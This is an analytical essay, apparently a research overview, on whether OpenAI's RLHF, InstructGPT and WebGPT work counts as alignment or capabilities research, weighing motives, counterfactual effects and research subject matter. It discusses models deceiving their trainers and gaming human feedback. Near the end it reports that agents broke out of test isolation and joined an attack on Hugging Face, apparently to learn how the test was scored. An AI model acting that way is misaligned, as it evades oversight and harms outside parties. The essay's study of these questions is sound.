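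The argument has a gap, because trial and error might be enough only if researchers do a lot of it early, and an additional project could then decide the outcome. Ngo had already objected to the attitude behind Wentworth's accusation. He accepted that people could criticise RLHF, but thought they should take seriously the possibility that alignment requires experiments on the largest models. He complained that the critics had put "shockingly little effort" into writing up their arguments, and said that trusting your own intuitions because you can't imagine how they might be wrong is also a way of not really trying. With the extra requirement, the test is no longer a test of purpose, because a researcher who sincerely wants to prevent extinction can fail it for having a different theory of how extinction would happen.

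### Christiano's account and Wentworth's retraction

Christiano supplied the evidence that changed Wentworth's mind. He had talked with members of the WebGPT team early on, when they were wondering whether the project's risks were significant, and had told them that the case for significant risk was very weak. He believed the project would probably not have happened if there had been more convincing arguments that the research would do harm.

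Wentworth accepted that this disproved his position. He edited his original comment, apologised, and wrote that he was now convinced the team had been trying to solve problems that could kill people.

He was arguably more generous than the evidence required. Christiano was describing WebGPT, whereas the accusation covered all of OpenAI's work on RLHF. The two teams overlapped, so it is reasonable to extend the conclusion to InstructGPT, but nobody in the exchange described a similar discussion about that project. The conversations Christiano reported were about possible harm. A team can check that a project is not dangerous without asking whether it makes the world safer, and Wentworth had asked for both. When pressed for details, Christiano said he could not remember which discussions took place early and which shortly before or after publication. He had only indirect knowledge of how OpenAI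 made decisions, and called his view of what would have happened a guess.

Even so, his account is the best evidence about motives in the exchange. It describes what people did before the results were in, and he was there for part of that time. It is also specific enough that other team members could have contradicted it.

Wentworth still maintained that RLHF makes alignment harder. In his view, the training rewards any habit that hides bad behaviour from the human judges, even by accident, and even in models too simple to deceive anyone on purpose. He considered it a step backwards for both outer alignment (giving a system the right objective) and inner alignment (getting it to actually pursue the objective it was trained on). He now held that the researchers were honestly working on alignment and that their work had set it back. Both can be true, so the purpose test is not enough for someone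 who cares about results.

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano stands by his reasons for having worked on RLHF but rejects the assumption that progress in RLHF is automatically progress in alignment. A commenter on the post accepted that John Schulman, whose team he thought had built ChatGPT, was motivated by safety, but used this to challenge the defence that somebody else would have built such a system anyway. If the people who made chatbots commercially attractive were themselves worried about safety, their work is poor evidence of what the rest of the industry would have done without them. Good motives can therefore make it easier to blame the safety community for a harmful result.

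### What motives predict

Habryka conceded to Nanda that reasoning about people's motives is "iffy" and said he would be more hesitant about it in future, but he did not want to give it up. He cared about how the people at OpenAI would act once they had extremely powerful AI, and he thought that would depend a great deal on what they wanted. He said he had predicted the behaviour of most people there, including much of the safety work, more successfully by assuming that they wanted to do cool things with capabilities, "sometimes with a thin safety veneer on top".

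This is a good reason to study motives even if they are useless for judging a finished project. When the evidence changes, a team that chose a project for its effect on risk should be willing to drop it, while a team that chose it for the excitement will look for a new justification. But Habryka offered no list of predictions that others could score, and his assumption had misled him about WebGPT. He was surprised to learn how large a role had been played by people he knew and believed to be motivated mainly by safety. He said he would probably have to revise his views.

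Knowing why a small team at OpenAI built WebGPT, a web-browsing model, also does little to help an outsider predict what the company's executives will do with a far more powerful model. Christiano thought the decision to train WebGPT was unusually responsive to arguments about harm, partly because Hilton was involved, but he feared that OpenAI was fairly likely to do risky things in other cases, even against quite good arguments.

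The executives' motives were hard to judge even from inside the company. In his 2022 post, Hilton wrote that he thought OpenAI's leadership cared about reducing existential risk. Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had reviewed a draft. In May 2024, more than a year after leaving the company, Hilton wrote that he was less sure what the leadership had believed or cared about, although he stood by most of the rest of the post. In March 2026 he added a warning that OpenAI and its leadership have a strong tendency to make misleading statements.

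## Classifying a project by its effect on risk

A project passes the effect test if the world is safer with it than it would have been without it, regardless of the motives behind it. Engineers who only want a better product can do safety work by accident, and researchers who are deeply worried about extinction can spend years on capabilities research without realizing it. Wentworth came to roughly this view of the people behind RLHF.

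The test appeals to anyone who cares about results, but it is very hard to apply because nobody can observe what would have happened without the project. Taken literally, it is also too broad, since it would count a fire at a chip factory as safety work if the fire made the world safer by delaying dangerous AI. The test therefore needs another rule to determine what it applies to, and people arguing over InstructGPT and WebGPT all assume that it applies to research projects.

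### What goes into the estimate

A project can lower risk by producing knowledge, for example about how a training method fails. It can raise risk through *acceleration*, which means that more powerful AI systems arrive sooner, leaving less time for safety research. Both effects depend on the *counterfactual*, meaning what would have happened without the project, including who else would have done the work and when. If another laboratory would have published the same method a year later, the project's effects are limited to providing the knowledge a year earlier and any speed-up in AI that resulted from the earlier publication. The counterfactual also includes what the researchers would have worked on instead, which might have been better.

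As a formula:

$$\text{net reduction in risk} = K - h\,a - W$$

Here $K$ is the reduction in risk from learning things earlier than the world otherwise would have, and $a$ is the number of weeks by which the project brings powerful AI forward, after allowing for what others would have done. Each week lost raises risk by $h$, and the team's next-best work would have reduced risk by $W$.

The numbers in this example are invented. Ten researchers spend a year teaching a language model to admit when it is unsure. The knowledge they gain lowers the probability of a catastrophe from AI by 12 in a million, each lost week raises it by 8 in a million, and the team's other idea would have lowered it by 6 in a million.

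| Assumed acceleration | Knowledge gained | Cost of acceleration | Compared with doing nothing | Compared with the team's other idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| half a week | 12 | 4 | +8 | +2 |
| 1 week | 12 | 8 | +4 | −2 |
| 2 weeks | 12 | 16 | −4 | −10 |

The world is safer than if the team had taken a year off only if the project speeds up AI by less than a week and a half. That threshold drops to about five days if the other idea counts. Nobody can measure the acceleration from a single project that precisely.

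Whether to subtract $W$ depends on the decision. Someone choosing between two jobs should subtract it, but someone asking whether a finished project did harm probably should not, because a project can be worse than the alternative and still have helped.

### WebGPT: setting a direction

Habryka called WebGPT one of OpenAI's most harmful projects because he worried about where the research would lead, not because he thought GPT-3 with a browser was dangerous. He described the project as roughly "reinforcement learning on the internet" and considered this close to the worst direction AI could take. In his view, such training strongly rewards a model for acting on its own initiative, in a setting where its actions can have permanent effects and people can't supervise every step. He expected most of the harm to come from others following OpenAI's example, and said the start-up Adept already seemed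 to be doing something similar.

His description fits WebGPT only loosely. The best version was not trained with reinforcement learning, and the browser could only search and follow links. Christiano pointed out that where the team did use reinforcement learning, the reward came from people's judgements, not from long-term consequences on the internet. But people who copy the project might not keep these limits, so they do not fully answer Habryka's worry about followers.

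Hilton had tried to answer this worry in advance in his post on truthful models. He argued that restricting a model's access to the outside world makes it much safer only if the restrictions are severe, and that severe restrictions hinder research. He thought experiments with weak models help researchers find problems while the stakes are low and give laboratories practice in assessing them. But he wanted people to think carefully before training models on tasks that require real effects on the world.

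Habryka agreed that it was generally reasonable to look for risky behaviour early. He thought such work needed strong safeguards and a clear message that researchers should soon stop doing it, and that WebGPT had lacked that message. The argument about expense alarmed him because precautions usually cost something, and he expected OpenAI to take the obvious ones anyway.

Christiano defended the project by arguing that the danger from AI comes mostly from models that pursue a goal in ways people do not understand, or that behave well in training while aiming at something else. He thought that making models smarter contributes most to this danger. On this view, restricting what a model can do is a bad tradeoff, because getting the same useful work then takes a smarter model. He also expected that a model able to cause a catastrophe with internet access could very likely cause one without it.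 If a successor to WebGPT found ways to score well without doing what people wanted, he argued, the field would learn a lot from the example, with almost no direct harm.

Christiano said he would see WebGPT very differently if it accounted for more than 0.1% of the risk from OpenAI's activities. Habryka thought 1% was a better starting guess, since the project took up 4 or 5% of the research staff and was close to commercial use. Christiano replied that the direct risk came overwhelmingly from training smarter models and from deploying AI to the public. If indirect effects counted too, such as helping OpenAI raise money, he would move back towards the project's share of the company's activities. Much of the tenfold gap between the two figures therefore came from whether to count indirect effects.

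Habryka and Christiano also disagreed about how much WebGPT sped up AI development. Habryka guessed that the average OpenAI researcher did about ten times as much to bring powerful AI closer as one at DeepMind, and perhaps a hundred times as much as one at most AI research organisations. He gave no calculation for these multiples. WebGPT seemed worse to him than OpenAI's usual capabilities research because it could make AI far more profitable. Christiano thought almost all acceleration came from building larger models or from products that bring in money and attention. He conceded that WebGPT was a cool use of AI and might draw people in. He could imagine this making its publication harmful on balance, but he did not believe it did.

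In *What just happened?* (2026), Richard Ngo calls WebGPT the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. Ngo joined OpenAI in 2021, and his understanding is that ChatGPT inherited a lot of WebGPT's code. A researcher who was on the team around that time described ChatGPT to him as "WebGPT minus the Web", meaning that the team kept the question-and-answer format and the training on human feedback but dropped the unreliable browser. If that is right, WebGPT sped up AI mainly through a product, the route Christiano considered most important, and the web access that Habryka objected to contributed little. Ngo's account is partly second-hand, and he does not estimate how much later ChatGPT would have appeared without WebGPT.

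### The earlier model from Facebook

Another participant in the 2022 discussion pointed out that Facebook AI Research had published a language model with access to a search engine six months before WebGPT. If OpenAI was following others' lead, WebGPT probably did less to speed up the field.

Habryka answered that the two systems belonged in different classes of risk. As he understood it, the Facebook system only added relevant documents to the text the model was reading, whereas WebGPT could start new searches, click on links and issue other commands. A commenter objected that the Facebook system also wrote its own search queries. The paper's wording suggested that a separately trained part of the system did this, but the only participant who considered this separation did not think it mattered, because the whole system would behave in much the same way.

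The precedent is good evidence that language models would have been searching the web at about the same time without OpenAI. That reduces WebGPT's share of both the harm from web search and any benefit, such as more truthful answers. The precedent is weaker evidence about when somebody else would have trained a model to operate a browser step by step, which was the part Habryka feared. Knowing which later projects took the idea from WebGPT would help settle that, but nobody in the discussion had traced them.

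### Christiano's case for RLHF

In January 2023, about two months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Christiano published *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, the most detailed defence of the technique on these grounds. He sees RLHF as the basic version of the simplest plausible way to align AI. In later versions, people may need help from AI to judge a model's actions. He expected the basic version to have problems, because consequences are hard to judge and a model might behave well until it could do damage too quickly for anyone to stop. But before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he talked to had no interest in these deeper problems, because they thought learning from expensive human judgements was impractical. He worked on RLHF partly to get people working on the deeper problems.

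He gives several reasons for thinking that this was valuable. Few people take an interest in a speculative failure of RLHF before anyone has built RLHF. Once the system exists, researchers can study how it fails instead of only arguing about it. Much earlier alignment research was necessary only if learning from human feedback took impossibly large amounts of data, so finding out that it did not should have redirected effort. Debate and other proposals for supervising stronger models use the same parts as RLHF. And a community that avoided everything useful would have little engineering experience for putting any alignment method into practice.

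The main objection under the effect test is that RLHF makes AI more useful and profitable, and so brings dangerous systems closer. Christiano replies that RLHF was not very important to the companies' income at the time. He writes that training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well, and that other tricks can fix many of the obvious problems. He also argues that as RLHF became more important commercially, somebody was more certain to develop it anyway. Because safety researchers are a small part of the field and are not trying to speed it up, he expects their accidental contribution to be a small part of total progress.

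In a footnote he added much later, he makes what he calls a wild guess about how much he sped up AI. His work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 may have put him among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI, though not the top ten, and may have brought powerful AI forward by a few days. In the invented example above, the project would still reduce risk overall if it sped up AI by a few days.

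He also doubts that slowing AI down in this way would help. If companies avoid RLHF, people will underestimate their models for longer, and progress will be more abrupt when they find out. Researchers call this unused potential an *overhang*. He would also prefer training runs for transformative AI to cost $10 billion rather than $1 billion, because that would leave less room for a sudden increase in spending. He thinks most of the effective safety work will happen when people have systems much closer to being dangerous, which makes $h$ in the formula small.

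Ngo considers this kind of reasoning very slippery. People ordinarily expect that doing things earlier will let them do more later, so an overhang argument works only if some other shortage will hold progress back. Safety researchers have used such arguments to defend faster algorithms, higher investment and greater public awareness, and he thinks almost no shortage is left that could have this effect. Hardware was the best remaining candidate, but AI has since attracted an enormous amount of capital. He cites a figure of 39% of real economic growth in the United States in the first nine months of 2025. His objection is persuasive against people who apply the argument to every input at once, but less so against a claim about one input, which could still be true.

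Christiano responds more briefly to other objections, including one close to Wentworth's, that RLHF hides problems and so keeps people from fixing them. He answers that researchers can still train models without RLHF. They can also deliberately use weak judges and have stronger ones check the results, which gives them realistic examples of a model misleading its supervisors. He also thinks that without RLHF, companies would try many other superficial fixes before looking for a deep solution.

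Others hold that RLHF is more dangerous than imitation or carefully chosen prompts. He thinks this is probably false among equally useful models, but he is uncertain and wants experiments. If RLHF does have special dangers, he expects people to avoid them by understanding them, since hoping that nobody will think of the technique is unrealistic.

The last objection is that the whole approach can't work, so a first step has no value. Christiano accepts that this would be a powerful argument if true, but he disagrees for two reasons. Most of the predicted difficulties appear only at some unknown point beyond human ability, and nobody knows how readily models will learn to deceive trainers who take simple precautions. He writes that the existing arguments make deception plausible but can't justify 90% confidence rather than 50%.

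### The price of ChatGPT

Habryka was baffled that anyone could write this just after the success of ChatGPT. As far as he could tell, RLHF was nearly the only thing that distinguished ChatGPT from GPT-3. He guessed that ChatGPT, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's value, had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities research. He attributed at least half of that effect to RLHF. When UBS estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users in two months, he raised his estimate of its impact by half.

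Christiano thought other differences mattered much more. ChatGPT was a conversational assistant for the general public, while GPT-3 had been a service for developers. ChatGPT was also easy to access, its underlying model was better, and most people had not realised how good language models had become. He believed that a chatbot trained to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect, and that the public would have realised how good the models were by the time of GPT-4 anyway.

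There is little evidence comparing imitation with RLHF. OpenAI had released two similar models, text-davinci-002, which was trained to imitate highly rated answers, and text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons that showed a real but modest improvement from the first to the second. RLHF may not account for all of it, because OpenAI could have changed other parts of the training too. One commenter suggested that RLHF does more to prevent bad answers than to improve good ones, which matters a great deal to a company deciding whether to launch a chatbot.

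Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, seemed to support this when it turned aggressive in early 2023. Habryka thought it showed what companies get from the next-best method. But he relied on an outsider's guess that Microsoft had not used RLHF, and another commenter blamed poor training data, because older models without RLHF did not repeat themselves the way Sydney did.

In 2026, Ngo still uses Sydney as evidence against Christiano. He also cites the finding that contractors preferred the smallest InstructGPT model to a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size. He takes the larger model to have been trained on demonstrations, but the published comparison was with the original GPT-3, which had no such training. Since InstructGPT was trained with both demonstrations and RLHF, the result does not show which of them caused the preference.

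Christiano at first called the $10 billion figure totally unreasonable. He objected that if every notable event in AI got this much credit, their combined effects would far exceed the total variation in investment. To explain the figure, Habryka then put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, including internal spending at companies like Google and Microsoft. He thought that about half of this could vary from year to year, and that successful products explained about half of the variation, or $50 billion to $125 billion. ChatGPT, by far the biggest AI product in years, needed to account for only 8 to 20% of that to reach $10 billion.

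Christiano had not realised that Habryka was defining investment so broadly, and was probably happy to agree on that definition, since $10 billion was an increase of only 2 to 5%. He thought such an increase might bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, and put the full effect of ChatGPT's release at one to four weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. He expected the new money to go more directly towards AGI than most AI investment does, and saw a small chance that the race between companies would become much worse. A third participant thought Habryka's totals were inflated and guessed that the major companies together invested $50 billion, which would make $10 billion a 20% increase. However, a smaller total would presumably also have led Habryka to a smaller number for ChatGPT.

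After clearing up their misunderstanding, two well-informed people still differed by a factor of at least two, and by sixteen at the extremes. That difference is more than enough to reverse the verdict in the invented example. They also disagreed about whether the effect was positive or negative, since Christiano thought an earlier public awakening to AI was "plausibly positive".

### Would somebody else have done it?

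A commenter on Christiano's essay argued that the safety researchers' work on RLHF made no difference if others would have developed it anyway, and did harm by advancing capabilities if they would not have. Christiano rejected both claims, replying that most science and engineering has its effect by making things happen sooner, and that a harmful side effect has to be weighed against the benefits before calling the overall effect negative.

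His own account is that RLHF was always going to happen. His group did it before it mattered commercially, so that researchers could start earlier on what came next. By the time it was worth a lot of money, others would have had it too. This is a consistent way to claim a large benefit and a small acceleration. (Habryka remembered hearing something different before ChatGPT, when people who worked on RLHF told him that it might well not happen without them.)

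This argument works only if the early start was useful, and Christiano concedes that the methods meant to build on RLHF mostly did not work well with models like GPT-3. He had expected debate and similar methods to become interesting with models about two orders of magnitude smaller than they did. Researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on something better suited to small models. That reduces $K$ and increases $W$. He thinks the best argument that safety researchers did harm is instead that they helped to train large language models in the first place.

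Ngo adds that the "somebody else" in this argument included other groups that described their work as alignment. Geoffrey Irving led work on human feedback and language models at OpenAI before moving to DeepMind, where he helped start its first large language model, Gopher, in 2020 and later led Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. Anthropic, the other main competitor, had such a group too. Each group could say, perhaps correctly, that the others would have gone ahead without it. But if all of them had held back, the delay might have been much longer than if only one had stopped. Estimating the effect of each project separately assigns each participant a small share of the blame and can miss most of their combined effect.

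### The case against capabilities work at any laboratory

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applied the effect test to whole organisations. In *Thoughts on AGI organizations and capabilities work* (2022), Rob Bensinger sets out Soares's view that capabilities work was a bad idea at the time and that publishing it was worse. Soares thought OpenAI's effect on the world was clearly negative and came almost entirely from doing and sharing capabilities work. He thought the same of DeepMind, Google Brain and Facebook's laboratory. He credited OpenAI with a more serious effort on alignment than Google or Facebook made, but did not think this came close to making up for the harm.

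Soares accepts that more capable models would teach people something about alignment, and that some trial and error with powerful systems is unavoidable. He distinguishes research that many people can do in parallel from research that has to be done in sequence because each idea must mature before the next can begin. He thinks better models help mainly with the parallel kind, while progress on alignment depends on the sequential kind, which extra staff can't speed up much. Anyone who agrees will care a lot about every week lost. They will also value the knowledge from projects like InstructGPT less, because researchers still had much to learn from the models that already existed.

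He does not want to wait for an agreement between laboratories. Someone who decides not to speed up AI gives the world a little more time, even if nobody else does the same.

A commenter replied that a promising doctoral student who avoids capabilities research delays AGI by about zero and becomes a worse researcher. He guessed that if the most worried fifth of the field left capabilities research, progress would slow by 5 to 10%, and the people who remained would be the least inclined to listen to warnings. Another commenter answered that almost anyone's effect on alignment is also about zero, so the small size of one person's effect can't be used as an argument for only one side. That seems right. The point about who remains is stronger because it concerns the quality of later decisions as well as their timing, but it assumes that worried researchers inside a laboratory can change what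 it does.

### What happened afterwards

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of RLHF* (2023), a survey of more than 250 papers, already describes RLHF as the industry's default alignment technique. RLHF's rapid spread suggests that companies found it more valuable than Christiano had allowed, but also that he was right to think they would have wanted it sooner or later.

Habryka's forecast about WebGPT seems at first glance to have been right. In 2025 and 2026 several companies were selling agents, systems that browse and carry out tasks on the web, and some agents had caused real damage. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 700 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had joined an attack on the company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability.

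The same incident can also support Christiano's side. Isolation had failed as a protection, and METR judged that the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the test was scored. Christiano had hoped to see systems gaming their scores early and with almost no harm, so that people could learn from it, but this case came late and had an outside victim.

None of this shows what WebGPT caused. The agents of 2026 ran on far more capable models, and many researchers had worked on their training since WebGPT. A program that uses a browser is an obvious product, and companies would have had strong reasons to build one even without WebGPT. Similarly, ChatGPT's success shows that a chatbot that does what people ask is worth a lot of money, but not how much later one would have appeared if OpenAI's Alignment team had worked on something other than InstructGPT.

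In 2022 Ngo defended experiments on the largest models. By 2026 he thought that alignment researchers had played a major part in advancing capabilities, and that this had made the distinction between alignment and capabilities research mostly meaningless. Yet he says he is not confident that the acceleration was bad for the world, because he can't reliably reason about consequences on that scale. He is confident only that people who tend to produce the opposite of what they promised should not have great power.

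Readers of the first post in his series, also called *What just happened?*, asked how he was judging what would have happened otherwise. One suggested that capabilities had been much easier to advance than alignment, so perhaps no available strategy would have done much better. Another thought it was good that Anthropic existed, even though it had accelerated AI, because one of the leading companies was now deeply concerned about losing control of AI and would probably support efforts to pause.

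Ngo advises distrusting claims about a project's marginal effect, as one would distrust an investor who promises to sell just before a bubble bursts. He would rather people chose research that would still be good if many others copied them. A researcher from a group called ACS replied that such restraint is hard to keep up. In early 2023 the group had discussed ways to get more out of language models, such as letting them work through a problem in writing. It published nothing about them, continued its theoretical work, and had trouble raising money and keeping people. If withholding these ideas delayed anything, the effect test would count that in the group's favour, even though there is no paper to classify.

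## Classifying a project by what it studies

Outsiders can rarely verify a project's purpose or its effect on risk, but they can see what it studied and how. Some people therefore classify research by its question and method alone. On this view, a project is alignment research if it studies how to give AI systems the right aims, and capabilities research if it studies how to make them more able. Two teams that run the same experiment get the same label, even if one is worried about human extinction and the other is developing a product.

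The test needs a definition of alignment research that includes some questions and excludes others. The usual definition has trouble with this.

### Why the distinction might collapse

A system is usually defined as aligned if it does what its designers or users intend. But designers intend their systems to be capable. The people who build a chess program intend it to win, so a version that wins more often is both more capable and closer to what they intended. By this reasoning, any improvement the designers wanted is progress in alignment, so the definition doesn't separate alignment research from capabilities research.

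Participants in online discussions of AI risk have supported this argument with examples from published work. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues at OpenAI proposed debate as a way to align AI systems with human goals. In one of their experiments, debate made a program more accurate at classifying images, which is a standard measure of capability. The other main example cited in these discussions is RLHF. If alignment makes products better, companies will pay for it, and it may be less neglected than people who fund safety work believe.

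The debate example is weaker than it looks because the program whose accuracy improved was standing in for a human judge. It was given only a few pixels of each image, while the debaters had the whole image. Its higher score is evidence that a weak judge can learn from stronger debaters, which is a result about supervision.

Even people who define capabilities and alignment work separately find a large overlap. The blog post *Capabilities ∩ alignment research* defines capabilities work as enhancing and expanding what AI systems can do, and alignment work as making them safe, reliable and consistent with human values. It lists topics that belong to both, including RLHF, scalable oversight, instruction following and factual accuracy. One of its questions about factual accuracy is how tool use can improve it, which is a fair description of WebGPT. The list also includes ways to get better reasoning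 out of a finished model. Because so many topics belong to both categories, knowing a project's topic rarely settles a dispute about how to classify it.

### What a system is trying to do

One view distinguishes alignment, which concerns what a system is trying to do, from capability, which concerns how well it does it. A chess program that loses because it can't look far enough ahead is still trying to win, so improving its search is capabilities research. A program that could win but plays for a draw has an alignment problem.

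Under this definition, much progress, such as faster chips and better training software, has nothing to do with alignment. An AI system could be highly competent without any compassion, as a human sociopath can be. Developers can make a lot of money from such a system without making it honest and kind, at least while they can keep it under control. Conversely, working out which rewards make a system honest and kind would be alignment research, even if the system became no better at its job.

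The objection that faster chips do improve alignment relies on the broad definition, under which any better answer counts as better alignment. The argument is that GPT-4 gives people what they want more often than GPT-3 does, mainly because of more computation. But GPT-4 is a poor test case, since OpenAI also trained it on human feedback.

It is harder to tell whether a system couldn't do something or wasn't trying to. Hilton tries to draw this line for truthfulness with the idea of a negligent falsehood, one that the model could have avoided. For InstructGPT, the answer depends on whether OpenAI was right that RLHF mostly "unlocked" abilities that GPT-3 already had. If so, the project mainly changed what the model was trying to do.

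### Methods that keep working beyond human ability

Other people reserve "alignment" for methods that continue to work after AI systems have become much more capable than people and their institutions. They consider the distinction between alignment and capabilities research clear. In their view, capabilities research is going well, but nobody has a good plan for making a far more capable system care about human survival. They think technical work to reduce the risk of extinction should leave aside problems that companies will solve anyway to make their products work.

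This definition excludes ordinary RLHF unless somebody shows that it still works when the model is more capable than its judges. But researchers can't yet test any method on such systems, so the label would depend on a forecast, much as it does under the effect test. A milder version requires only that a project study how to supervise systems beyond human ability, which a reader can check from the paper. Scalable oversight then qualifies even if every method so far turns out to fail.

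### Properties of systems and properties of research

In *Defining alignment research*, Ngo (2024) argues that "alignment" and "capabilities" are good terms for describing AI systems but poor ones for describing research. Machine-learning researchers used to judge a model by the task they had trained it for. Since large language models arrived, they have expected performance on many tasks to rise together, and Ngo calls this general ability "capabilities". "Alignment" concerns the goals a network may come to represent internally, which may not match anybody's values.

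Research is harder to sort, because a discovery about neural networks usually has several uses. Ngo cites a finding that AI critics could identify hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that had been rated flawless. Such critics can catch a model misbehaving and also supply better data for training the next one. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, lets people inspect the model and also get better performance from it. The theorists at MIRI kept their research secret partly because they thought it might advance capabilities. Even when researchers agree on the effects, they disagree about which are good, as they did over RLHF.

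Similarly, OpenAI's chief scientist wrote in September 2026 that concrete progress on alignment has been "very intertwined with general AI progress" (Pachocki, 2026, *An Alien Mind*). His examples include RLHF and reading a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions. The latter became useful only once models began to reason in writing.

Yet he treats alignment and capability as separate properties of a system. He defines *goal alignment* as whether a system tries to accomplish the goal people set for it, and *value alignment* as whether it acts on good principles even when its instructions conflict or the situation is new. He admits that the boundary is blurry, and he fears that progress on alignment may not sufficiently outpace progress in general intelligence. That fear would make no sense if more capable systems were automatically better aligned. The collapse argument is most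 convincing for goal alignment. InstructGPT also mostly achieved goal alignment, since it followed instructions to be offensive more thoroughly than GPT-3 did.

In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman treats safety, security, alignment and capability as four requirements, each with its own standards, that OpenAI wants to advance together. He says the first three are becoming "almost the bottleneck to development". The blog post *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) also treats alignment as a trend separate from capability. It reports that more capable models are better aligned on several measures, but that the improvement is too small for the higher stakes their abilities bring.

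A company that builds the newest models benefits from the belief that alignment research needs those models, so the executives' testimony deserves some suspicion. There is less reason to suspect Pachocki's, because he also hopes that companies will slow down voluntarily until they share safety standards.

### Ngo's two axes

Ngo expects people to keep using the labels "alignment" and "capabilities", so he proposes defining them by the character of the research. He first sets aside *applications research*, his term for work that improves performance in a narrow area and is unlikely to carry over to others. He thinks most machine-learning research is of this kind and is neither alignment nor capabilities research.

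His first axis runs from the average case to the worst case. Most research tries to improve how a model usually performs, while alignment researchers mainly want to prevent its worst behaviour, which may be very rare and may occur only when the model predicts that it won't be detected. He compares this with computer security, which good programmers would in principle build into everything. In practice, security takes different skills and seldom gets done unless it is some team's main job.

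The second axis runs from engineering, which tries to make things work, to science, which tries to understand them. Ngo divides science further, because a science of training methods may only produce better training methods. He uses a distinction from psychology, where behaviourists such as B. F. Skinner studied only outward behaviour, while cognitivists studied the thinking behind it. He compares machine learning today to psychology in the 1950s, since most researchers study how training data shapes behaviour. He expects this approach to work less well for models that behave consistently across many tasks, because people can't deduce a model's motives from its behaviour alone.

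He gives one central example for each combination:

| | Average case | Pessimistic case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Scaling (training larger models) | RLHF | Adversarial robustness (resisting inputs designed to fool a model) |
| Behaviourist science | Optimisation science (how training works) | Scalable oversight | AI control (limiting the damage a hostile model could do) |
| Cognitivist science | Concept-based interpretability (finding human concepts in a model) | Mechanistic interpretability (working out a model's internal computations) | Agent foundations (the theory of goal-directed systems) |

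Research near the top left corner is capabilities research, and research near the bottom right is alignment research. Everything else falls on a spectrum between them. RLHF is right next to scaling, and scalable oversight is in the exact centre.

Ngo calls the placements subjective. For instance, he puts adversarial robustness under engineering because its best remedies are makeshift, although the subject has also had plenty of rigorous science. His choice of axes also depends on a judgement about effects, since he picked the traits he expects to help prevent a catastrophe. Making that judgement once for a whole type of research is easier than making it for every project. But someone who agrees with Christiano that people learn to fix a method by building a simple version of it will see less reason to rank engineering so low.

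Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, thought Ngo's answers were in the right direction but suggested changes, including replacing "cognitivist" with *gears-level*, a term for research that explains the mechanism behind a result. A study can look inside a model and still be superficial, for example if it finds only that changing some parameter raises performance.

She would also replace the worst case with *robustness*. It is unclear which situations an "average" covers, and rare failures can have systematic causes. A fragile method is good enough if people can tolerate failures and correct the system after each one, while a robust method is for situations where they can't tolerate even one. This resembles Wentworth's distinction between worlds where trial and error works and worlds where it doesn't.

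Kosoy adds an axis for whether research covers both the AI and the human. She thinks a theory of alignment has to explain human preferences too, because people are confused about what they want, and ideally it would use the same theory of agents for people and machines. She also values mathematical precision, though perhaps only as a part of robustness. She concedes that research at the good end of most of these axes can still advance capabilities. She favors it because she thinks superficial, fragile research is often enough to advance capabilities but is unlikely to solve alignment.

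### Assessing each risk separately

Another proposal is to drop the labels "safety" and "capabilities", because a project can reduce one risk from AI and increase another. Scalable oversight gives AI systems more accurate feedback, so they are less likely to learn goals that conflict with human ones. But it also makes the systems easier to sell, which may bring forward misuse, arms races and models that deceive their trainers. An assessor would instead list the project's expected effect on each risk and benefit, and might call it "safety research" as a term of praise if it seemed better for humanity than most alternatives.

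The proposal returns to classifying projects by their effects, which are hard to estimate, instead of by their content. Its advantage is that people can see where they disagree. Habryka and Christiano might have largely agreed on whether WebGPT made models more truthful, but disagreed sharply on whether it encouraged others to train models on the open web. A single label of "safety" or "capabilities" hides this. However, a funder can't easily use a list of eight effects to decide who may apply for a grant.

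### The verdicts on InstructGPT and WebGPT

| Definition or method | InstructGPT | WebGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Doing what designers intend | Both labels: it followed requests better, as its designers intended | Both labels: it answered questions better, as its designers intended |
| What the system is trying to do | Mostly alignment: it redirected abilities that GPT-3 probably had | Mixed: the browser was a new ability, while the feedback rewarded supported claims |
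| Methods that work beyond human ability | Not alignment: people judged the answers unaided | Partly alignment: it studied help for human judges, though references can mislead them |
| Ngo's axes | Nearer capabilities: engineering, tested mainly on ordinary requests | Nearer the middle: engineering combined with a study of oversight |
| Kosoy's version | Nearer capabilities: it corrected failures without explaining them | Much the same, with some attention to what human judges can check |
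| Risk by risk | No label: fewer invented facts, but easier misuse and faster commercial progress | No label: more truthful answers, but misplaced trust in citations and a precedent for web access |

Ngo placed RLHF and scalable oversight on his grid, but neither of the two projects. He put RLHF in the pessimistic column. InstructGPT could arguably go further left, because its training rewarded the answers contractors preferred on everyday requests and did little to search for rare failures.

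WebGPT's subject fits alignment research better than InstructGPT's under the strict definition and on both sets of axes, because WebGPT investigated how people can judge answers that they couldn't easily check themselves. InstructGPT's subject fits better only if alignment means changing what a system is trying to do. Habryka, however, thought InstructGPT was more relevant to safety than WebGPT.

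### What counts as AI safety

All these definitions concern alignment research. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider the wider category of safety work and reject any restriction by subject or method. They hold that a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and use of AI systems. This version of the purpose test covers both disputed projects if Hilton and the InstructGPT team described their aims accurately. Harding and Kirk-Giannini list RLHF and scalable oversight among research on reducing harm, and they accept that one project can belong to several fields.

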